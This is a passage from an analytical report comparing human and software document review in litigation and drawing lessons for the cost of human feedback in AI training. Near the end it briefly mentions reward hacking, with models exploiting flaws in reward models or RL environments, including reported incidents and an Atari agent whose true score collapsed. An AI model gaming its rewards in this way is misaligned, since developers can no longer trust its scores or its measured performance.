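The new teams disagreed on 1,487 documents and agreed on 70 percent, about the same rate as GDPval's experts. Most of that agreement was on irrelevant documents, which is why the overlap was so much lower.

The choice of standard also changed the results. Judged against the original review, one team had 49 percent recall and 20 percent precision. Against a standard in which a senior lawyer had settled the new teams' disagreements, the same decisions had 77 percent recall and 61 percent precision. A developer who measures an AI judge against a single group of experts faces the same problem.

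### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review uses a classifier trained on lawyers' decisions to find relevant documents. In a common version, continuous active learning, the work goes like this:

1. A lawyer who knows the case defines what counts as relevant and finds some examples, often with a keyword search.
2. Reviewers label these documents relevant or not relevant.
3. A classifier learns which words and phrases distinguish the two groups, and gives every unread document a score. Spam filters work in much the same way.
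4. Reviewers label the documents with the highest scores.
5. The classifier learns from the new labels and ranks the remaining documents again. Steps 4 and 5 repeat.
6. Reviewers stop when the highest-ranked unread documents are hardly ever relevant.
7. They label a random sample of the documents they never read, to estimate how many relevant ones they have missed.

Earlier methods trained the classifier on documents chosen at random or on those with the least certain classifications, then applied it to the rest. Cormack and Grossman (2014) compared both approaches with continuous active learning on eight review tasks. According to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, continuous active learning reached high recall with less work in all eight. One advantage is that lawyers train the classifier by labeling the documents most likely to be relevant, which they would have to read anyway.

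The final sample might work out as follows. Reviewers read 50,000 of a million documents and find 20,000 relevant ones. They then label 2,400 of the 950,000 unread documents and find 12 that are relevant, or 0.5 percent. That suggests they missed 0.5 percent of 950,000, or 4,750, and gives an estimated recall of

20,000 / (20,000 + 4,750) = 81 percent

With only 12 relevant documents in the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 89 percent. Labeling the sample takes 48 hours at 50 documents an hour.

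The estimate also assumes that reviewers label the sample correctly, because random sampling can't correct for mistakes they make consistently. If they overlook a third of the relevant documents in the sample, the true count is 18 and recall is 74 percent.

Lawyers have used this method on much larger collections. *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with an estimated 3,448,540 responsive documents. A sample of the discarded documents suggested that the review had missed 251,551 responsive ones, for a recall of 92.7 percent.

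### The study that made the case for software

The best-known evidence for technology-assisted review is Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study. They used results from a 2009 research competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Lawyers wrote a mock complaint and seven requests for documents, and a senior lawyer made the final decision on what each request covered.

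Grossman and Cormack compared the software-assisted results of two teams, one from the University of Waterloo and one from the search company H5, with the decisions of law students and professional reviewers. The students and professionals had labelled samples of about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack used those samples to estimate how well the same people would have done on the whole collection.

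| Subject of the request | Recall, software-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, software-assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
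| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The teams read an average of 1.9 percent of the collection per request. Waterloo spent about 30 hours on each of its four requests. Reading the whole collection once, at 100 documents an hour, would have taken about 8,400 hours.

The difference in precision was too large to be due to chance, although the difference in average recall could have been. Manual precision was so low partly because relevant documents were rare. Only about 2,500, or 0.3 percent of the collection, concerned the prepaid transactions. A reviewer who wrongly marks just 4 percent of the others as relevant will select more than 30,000 irrelevant documents. Ranking the collection first removes most of these chances for error.

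Grossman and Cormack also examined why reviewers had missed 211 relevant documents on two of the requests. They classified 65 percent of the misses as plain mistakes, such as passing over an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. They attributed another 31 percent to misreadings of the instructions and considered only 4 percent debatable. But they did the classifying themselves. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) notes that other researchers consider relevance inherently fuzzy and attribute less of the disagreement to human error.

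The comparison has other weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack chose the two of the eleven teams that they expected to make the best case for software, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. The winning method also relied heavily on people, since someone at Waterloo had read every document the team submitted. Keeling and colleagues therefore object to the common claim that the study proved software superior to human review. The study is good evidence that skilled people using software can beat ordinary reviewers who read everything, but not that people add nothing once the software has made its selection.

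Keeling and colleagues tried to measure what people add at that stage. Experts checked 1,602 documents that the software had selected and other reviewers had then screened. Human screening raised precision from 78 to 86 percent and lowered recall from 75 to about 72 percent. The reviewers had removed 218 documents, 57 of which the experts considered relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2021), who had found an error in the original figures, argued that such screening only trades recall for precision. That trade may still be worthwhile for a client who doesn't want to give an opponent thousands of irrelevant and possibly sensitive documents.

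### Courts, law firms and reviewers

None of the eight companies in RAND's study used the technology, often called predictive coding, for review. At the end of 2011, Pace and Zakaras couldn't find any publicly identified case in which anyone had. Lawyers worried that it would miss crucial evidence or let privileged documents through, and none wanted to be the first to defend it in court. Outside law firms also stood to lose money, because they received about 70 percent of what companies spent on producing documents.

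The first important ruling came in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote that computer-assisted review "should be seriously considered for use in large-data-volume cases", as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). According to Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, Peck cited the 2011 study for the principle that a review method should aim for higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

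Courts allowed parties to use review software but did not require it. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Judge Peck treated it as settled that a party could use the software. A year later, in *Hyles v. New York City*, the plaintiff asked him to make the city use it. Peck thought it would work better than the keyword searches the city preferred, but he refused because the side producing the documents is usually best placed to choose its own method.

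Keeling and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they used predictive coding regularly. But lawyers can adopt the software and still read most of the documents. In a 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave, a review team using an established ranking tool read 34,409 of 45,004 documents, or 76 percent, before stopping. Not every user gets the fifty-fold saving of the 2011 study.

The software has changed which documents people read more than it has removed the need for readers. Reviewers now label examples for the software, screen the documents it selects, check samples of the rest and look for privileged material. There is little evidence on how this affected their pay. Clients pay around $40 an hour, according to the survey. If staffing firms keep about a third, as Mercor does with AI trainers, a reviewer earns about $27 an hour, far below the $73 median for American lawyers. But reviewers' rates were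 already low in 2012, before the software was common, so the software doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Generative AI review

With generative AI, a lawyer writes a prompt describing which documents count as responsive, and a language model reads and categorizes each one. Reviewers don't have to label examples first, though checking and revising the prompt still takes some labelled documents. As with a rubric, the expert's time goes into writing criteria.

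Redgrave's test used documents from opioid litigation to compare aiR, a generative AI tool from the legal software company Relativity, with Relativity's older ranking tool and a team of 24 human reviewers. An independent expert reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that aiR had found 88 percent of these and the human team 64 percent. Precision, the share of documents marked responsive that actually were, was 29 percent for aiR and 39 percent for the team.

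Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argue that these figures come from two different tasks. The human team's result included only documents that the older software had ranked highly and a reviewer had then approved. Nobody screened the generative AI's selection. Treating both tools the same way gives these figures for recall:

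| Which documents count as found | Generative AI | Older ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the software selected | 88% | 97% |
| Only those that reviewers also approved | 60% | 64% |

The human team's recall was low mainly because the reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered responsive. They would have done the same with the documents the generative AI selected.

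The first row is a little unfair to generative AI because the older tool reached 97 percent by selecting three-quarters of the collection, which implies a precision of only about 9 percent. A better comparison is with a version of continuous active learning that needs a fixed number of labels. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, and it roughly matched the generative AI at both of the AI's possible settings. At 50 documents an hour and $40 an hour, those labels would cost $1,600, compared with about $27,500 for the 34,409 documents the team read.

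Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they have an interest in its success. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so all the recall figures have wide margins of error. The generative AI's 88 percent could be anywhere from 78 to 94 percent. A language model may also have learned about the famous opioid cases from its training data, an advantage it wouldn't have in an obscure dispute.

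Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98 percent reduction in lawyers' review time from the same study. That figure excludes the work of screening the documents the AI selects. At the measured recall and precision, the AI selected about 10,000 documents, about 7,200 of them irrelevant. If lawyers read all 10,000 before handing any over, the saving falls to about 70 percent, and recall falls too.

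Prices for generative AI review are uncertain. In a winter 2026 survey reported in ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse*, the most common price range was 26 to 50 cents per document, chosen by 21 percent of respondents. Another 36 percent didn't know or didn't pay by the document. For the summer survey, Robinson (2026) reports in *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document bands* that 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both kinds of review put generative AI in a lower price band than on-site lawyers, and none put it in a higher one. The prices may not include human checks, and Robinson is the chief marketing officer of a company that sells such reviews.

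At 26 to 50 cents per document, generative AI would cost $364,000 to $700,000 for the full archive of 1.4 million documents from which Redgrave took its collection. A classifier trained on a fixed 2,000 labels costs almost nothing extra to run on more documents, although its accuracy on the full archive is unknown. Generative AI may soon get much cheaper. A technology director quoted by the law firm Finnegan expects a price war because Relativity began including AI review in its basic service in October 2025 and competitors followed. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use the subscription covered or what the rest would cost.

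Courts have accepted generative AI faster than they accepted earlier document review software. In January 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn found no ruling that generative AI was a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive. In June, a federal court in California let LinkedIn use the generative AI tool aiR in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, treating it as another form of technology-assisted review. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs wanted information about the review process, but the court required them to first identify a specific problem with the documents they received. WilmerHale advises parties to negotiate before discovery starts if they want error rates.

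Because of confidentiality, a law firm can't simply give the cheapest available model access to an opponent's documents, even if the model is accurate. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 2026 ruling by a federal judge in Kansas that a defendant had violated a court order by giving an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. The defendant had argued that the files never left his own drive.

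### What carries over to AI training

Document review and AI training both use a limited number of human judgments to teach software to make many more. In both, the software can sometimes make better judgments than the people who trained it. Cormack and Grossman's classifier had a 36 percent overlap with Redgrave's expert, compared with 32 percent for the reviewers who trained it. The difference could be due to chance, but Cormack and Grossman report a similar result from earlier work. Such a result would make sense if many of the reviewers' errors were random, because random errors partly cancel out when a classifier learns from them, as they do when a reward model learns from people's comparisons.

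Continuous active learning also resembles collecting new comparisons as a model improves. But a lawyer's documents don't change in response to the classifier, so a random sample of the collection remains a fair test. Because a model's outputs do change during training, a developer has to repeat the audit of an AI judge.

In a lawsuit, the worst undetected errors are usually among the low-scoring documents, because lawyers often read the high-scoring ones before handing them over. It therefore makes sense for lawyers to check a sample of the documents they discarded. In AI training, the high-scoring outputs shape the model and usually nobody reads them, so a developer who copied the lawyers' method and sampled only the discarded outputs would miss the errors in the high-scoring ones.

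Judging relevance also takes much less time than judging quality. A reviewer can often decide in 36 seconds whether an email concerns a transaction, while GDPval's experts took 109 minutes per comparison, about 180 times as long. At 50 documents an hour, 2,000 relevance labels take 40 hours, while 2,000 judgments like GDPval's would take over 3,600. Lawyers mainly save time, because reviewers don't agree much more often about relevance than experts do about quality, as the Verizon reviewers showed.

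Finally, a lawsuit has an opposing party with a strong reason to look for mistakes. A lawyer has to certify that the search was reasonable, and if the other side learns from a witness or another document that an email is missing, it can ask the court to order a further search. This check is far from complete, because the other side doesn't see the discarded documents and, after *Schulte*, may not get the error rates either. AI developers' customers see a finished model's output, but not the judgments or scores used to train it. A developer could create a similar incentive by paying an outside team for each output it finds that scored highly but that experts would reject.

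## How far cost explains the move away from human comparisons

Lawyers had a financial reason to adopt review software, because most of what they spent on producing documents went to reading them. AI developers spend most of their money on computing, so a higher price for human judgment may matter less to them. Even if human judgment is what most limits training, they may have turned to AI feedback and outcome-only rewards for reasons that have little to do with the price of that judgment.

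### An estimate that labels cost more than computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue. They found that the estimated 2024 revenue of data-labeling vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor totaled about 3.1 times the reported cost of computing for that year's leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B.

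This ratio counts vendors' revenue from a year of work for every customer, whether or not the work went into a released model, but it counts computing costs only for each model's final training run. If a developer runs a hundred small experiments before one large run, the ratio includes the labels for every run but the computing for only the large one.

Vendor revenue is also a poor measure of what developers pay for judgments. It includes the vendor's margin and payment for work other than rating, as Mercor's does, but excludes labeling by developers' own staff. Developers presumably spent some of that money on the verifiable answers that replaced comparisons, so high revenue can't show that comparisons had become too expensive.

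Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the growth in labeling costs largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor was too small to cause an 88-fold rise in the total. The figure is probably an average of the vendors' separate growth rates. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to continue.

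They add two cases in which a developer published both its computing cost and the size of its dataset, and they assume that each label cost $100. The last column shows the price per label at which labels and computing would cost the same.

| Model | Computing | Labels at $100 each | Break-even price per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 labels, $14 million | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 labels, $60,000 | $0.60 |

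Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost more than computing even if the label price they assumed were ten times too high. But the true price could be lower still, since a mathematics problem with a published answer costs almost nothing and a model can write many of the others. The computing figures also leave out the cost of originally training the models that these projects improved. The two cases suggest that a small company adapting an existing model may spend more on labels than on computing, which is much less likely for a company that trains its own model from scratch.

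### What developers spend

None of the leading developers seems to publish its spending on human data, but reported budgets set some limits. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That leaves about $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else. (Epoch AI assumes that the $4.1 billion was all computing. If it included some data, the limit on data spending would be higher.)

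If human data had cost Anthropic 3.1 times its whole training bill, it would have cost $12.7 billion, more than the company's total expenses. Zhu and Kang counted only final training runs, so this doesn't contradict their result, but it shows how much the result depends on that choice. The closest known figure to a data budget comes from a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, which would be about a quarter of its 2025 training bill.

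The gap was wide in 2026 too. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all its customers in the same months was 7 percent of that. Mercor is only one vendor, and Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, so the true ratio for training is higher. Sacra puts Anthropic's total for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, so computing costs rose even faster in the third quarter.

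OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Scale AI expected $2 billion in sales from all its customers that year, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, made a far larger estimate for a different kind of human work, writing the text used to train 64 language models. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A trillion words would then cost about $2.1 billion. For most of the models, paying people to write the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The estimate is deliberately low. At the same rates, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*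 would cost about $86,000 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million.

Developers took most of this text from the web and paid almost nothing for it, so the estimate doesn't show what limits their training. Kandpal and Raffel argue that the writers deserve compensation. If developers had to pay them, expert judgments would be a much smaller share of the cost of human work.

### A million judgments of longer work

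Suppose a developer wants a million expert comparisons, about as many as Meta collected for Llama 2, at the $245 of the earlier example. They would cost $245 million. Now suppose the tasks become ten times as long, so that a professional needs about 67 hours for one instead of GDPval's 404 minutes. The new bill depends on what happens to the checking ratio:

| Tasks and checking ratio | Hours per judgment | Cost of a million | Share of Anthropic's 2025 training bill | Share of OpenAI's 2025 research and development |
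|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length, 27% | 1.8 | $245 million | 6% | 1% |
| Ten times longer, still 27% | 18.2 | $2.45 billion | 60% | 13% |
| Ten times longer, half the ratio (13.5%) | 9.1 | $1.23 billion | 30% | 6% |
| Ten times longer, ratio falls with the square root of length (8.5%) | 5.7 | $775 million | 19% | 4% |
| Ten times longer, ratio falls in proportion to length (2.7%) | 1.8 | $245 million | 6% | 1% |

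OpenAI could have paid for even the most expensive of these sets, at $2.45 billion. Buying one every year for five years would cost about $12 billion, or 2 percent of the roughly $600 billion it plans to spend on computing through 2030, a target reported by CGTN (2026). Anthropic would have struggled to buy one in 2025, because it would have used most of the money the company had left for salaries and everything else.

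Finding enough people could be harder than paying them. A million judgments of 18.2 hours each take 18.2 million hours. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor in a given week, and at ten hours a week each they would need 14 months, compared with six weeks for tasks of the original length. After 14 months the model would have changed, and the first comparisons would be out of date.

A developer may need far fewer than a million judgments, because returns diminish quickly and some small datasets have worked well. InstructGPT's 33,000 judgments would cost about $81 million at $2,450 each, or 2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 training bill. A leading developer could justify that expense if the judgments improved its models enough.

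### When checking costs more than doing

For a single task, human work compares less favourably with computing on cost. A 2026 estimate based on METR's public data found that leading models finish software tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3 percent of what a person would cost. The estimate multiplies each run's token use by list prices and covers only successful runs, which may be cheaper than failed ones. The percentage did not rise as models took on longer tasks.

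If the same figure held for GDPval, a deliverable that takes $361 of an expert's time would cost about $11 to produce with a model. Grading it would cost $86, eight times as much. For grading to cost no more than the model's work, a grader on the same wage as the expert who does the task would have to finish in 3 percent of the task time, or 12 minutes instead of 109. Only the last row of the scenario above meets that limit. The gap is smaller for PaperBench, where expert grading costs three times as much as the run.

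*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, helps explain when the gap would close. Longer tasks use more computing, but they would also take a person longer, so the model's cost can stay at the same fraction of the human cost. If it does, and the checking ratio also stays constant, grading would remain eight times as expensive however long the tasks became. The gap narrows if the model's cost becomes a larger fraction of the human cost. The essay's data is invented, so it doesn't show which will happen.

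Large numbers of agent runs are still expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs by nine models, or less than $2 per run. Having people judge each run for just ten minutes at $47 an hour, the average wage implied by GDPval's grading costs, would have cost about $170,000. Most of the runs didn't need human judges because programs could score them.

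In training, people should judge very few of the attempts. At $11 per attempt and $86 per judgment, judging every attempt would make training nine times as expensive, but judging one in a hundred would add only 8 percent. Christiano and colleagues already had people judge a similarly small share in 2017, when each judgment took only a few seconds. The expense of human judgment is therefore a good reason to use a reward model or a rubric, both of which can still be based on human judgment.

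### Is judgment the binding constraint?

An input can take a large share of the budget without being the binding constraint. Suppose the quality of a model is proportional to

Cᵃ × Jᵇ

where C is the amount of computing and J the number of judgments. The best way to divide a budget is to spend b/a times as much on judgments as on computing, whatever either one costs. If the price of a judgment rises tenfold, the developer buys a tenth as many and spends the same amount. At the best split, the last dollar spent on either input brings the same improvement, so neither is binding. One of them becomes binding when the developer can't get as much of it as it would like to buy.

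The evidence of this is fairly direct for computing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company often delays launches or holds back features because it lacks computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Both sources concern running finished models more than training them, though the two uses compete for the same chips.

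Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan sees what limits the company's work, but his claim is a judgment rather than a measurement. He also credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

Forecasters usually leave human feedback out of their models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses computing and algorithms to explain the length of tasks that AI can complete. Both models leave feedback out by assumption, so neither can be used to test whether it matters. A shortage of good judgments might also be mistaken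 for slower improvement in algorithms.

*What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* (Bhatia, 2026) reports a survey by Prolific, which recruits people to supply data and feedback. Of 121 qualified respondents, 30 percent named the limits of human feedback as their main bottleneck in safety and alignment work, 24 percent named evaluation, 22 percent gaps in theory, and 15 percent computing and other resources. With so few respondents, the lead of human feedback over evaluation could easily be due to chance. The question also covered only safety and alignment, and the respondents came from large companies and startups as well as leading developers.

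Only about one in six respondents to Prolific's survey chose cost as a general challenge, which put it last. More had trouble finding the right experts and explaining the work to them. Taken at face value, this weakens the case that price drove the move away from human comparisons. But Prolific sells access to people, so it benefits if customers believe that human feedback is scarce and that its price isn't the problem.

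The evidence therefore suggests that, overall, computing limits leading developers more than human judgment does. But judgment may well be the tighter limit in fields with no answer key and few qualified people, as it was for the Atari agent whose true score collapsed.

### Reasons other than price

Cost was probably not the main reason for the shift, because developers mostly replaced the cheaper human comparisons first. Constitutional AI replaced comparisons of short chat answers, saving about $183,000 if each comparison cost perhaps a dollar. Developers began using AI judges for long expert work later, and in some fields these judges still do no better than chance. Developers seem to have automated the judgments that were easiest to automate. Low cost was part of the attraction, as Lee and colleagues' tenfold saving suggests, but the papers on Constitutional AI and DeepSeek-R1 also give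 other motives.

Speed also helps explain the move away from human comparisons. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, and each one needed scores before the next could begin. Even if enough experts had judged every attempt in parallel, for free, at 109 minutes per step, the judging would have taken more than two years around the clock. Developers therefore need automatic scoring whatever people charge. Speed explains less about why they chose programs and AI judges over reward models trained on human comparisons, which would also be fast enough. Programs and AI judges save time mostly in preparation, because a developer can rewrite a test or a principle in an afternoon but needs weeks to collect new comparisons.

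Programs also grade more consistently than people. GDPval's experts agreed 71 percent of the time, while a test suite normally gives the same code the same result. But consistency is most useful when the check is accurate, and the maintainers in METR's study would have merged only about 40 percent of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

DeepSeek said it avoided reward models in reasoning tasks because they are vulnerable to reward hacking, but programs have also proved vulnerable. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also thinks more reinforcement learning may increase the risk of models behaving in unintended ways. Still, a program's loopholes are usually easier to close than a reward model's.

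Gains in ability probably best explain the use of outcome-only rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技. These models differed in other ways, and reinforcement learning can also use human feedback, so the scores don't isolate the effect of outcome-only rewards.

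The timing also fits the explanation that developers moved for better performance. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning at roughly the same time. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) also attributes a speed-up mainly to models that learned to reason at length through training on verifiable rewards. A developer that saw such gains would have wanted this kind of training even if human comparisons had been free.

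Another reason to stop relying on human verdicts is that models can become better at a task than the people who judge them. A rater who can't tell a good proof from a bad one gives a poor signal however much they are paid, while a program that checks formal proofs doesn't depend on a rater's skill. Such automatic checks help with mathematics and some code but do little for legal advice or business strategy.

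### Why spending on experts still rose

Mercor earned 70 percent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which suggests that developers are not moving away from human comparisons to spend less on people. Price still helps explain what developers hire experts to do. With $2,000, a developer can buy eight comparisons at $245 each, or one task with an automatic check that scores 320 attempts. As training runs get larger, each task is used more and becomes worth more, while a comparison still covers one pair of outputs unless a reward model extends it to others.

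Experts have therefore moved towards work that developers can reuse. In Bhatia's survey, 47 percent of respondents named designing evaluation methods among the human contributions they rely on most, ahead of preference feedback. The caution about vendors applies here too, but the result is consistent with the growth in rubrics and RL environments.

Better data can improve training without more human judgments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on datasets and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer model designs. The gains from data came from better collection and filtering of text, most of which people had written for other purposes.

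### Universities and small companies

Price explains much more of the move for groups with small budgets. A university group with $100,000 could buy about 400 expert judgments at $245 each, about a fifth of the 1,980 needed to grade one model on GDPval. Even without human graders, the group might not be able to afford to run the agents. One evaluation on PaperBench costs about $9,500 with an AI judge, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that testing six models three times each would cost over $150,000.

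Researchers could cut the computing for some older tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models, but for agent tests the reduction is only about a factor of 2 to 3.5. According to the article, a lack of money now limits academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists before a lack of technical ability does.

Small companies can more easily afford human judgment if they adapt an existing model to one narrow job, because they may need only a few hundred examples and their own employees may be the experts. But when computing costs as little as SkyRL-SQL's $360, almost any paid labeling becomes the largest expense, so these companies have good reason to use a stronger model's answers or an AI judge instead.

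These groups are also the least able to afford to check whether the cheaper AI judge is right. The audit described earlier, which measures an AI judge's agreement with experts to within 5 points, costs about $60,000. That is a small expense for OpenAI but more than half of the university group's budget.
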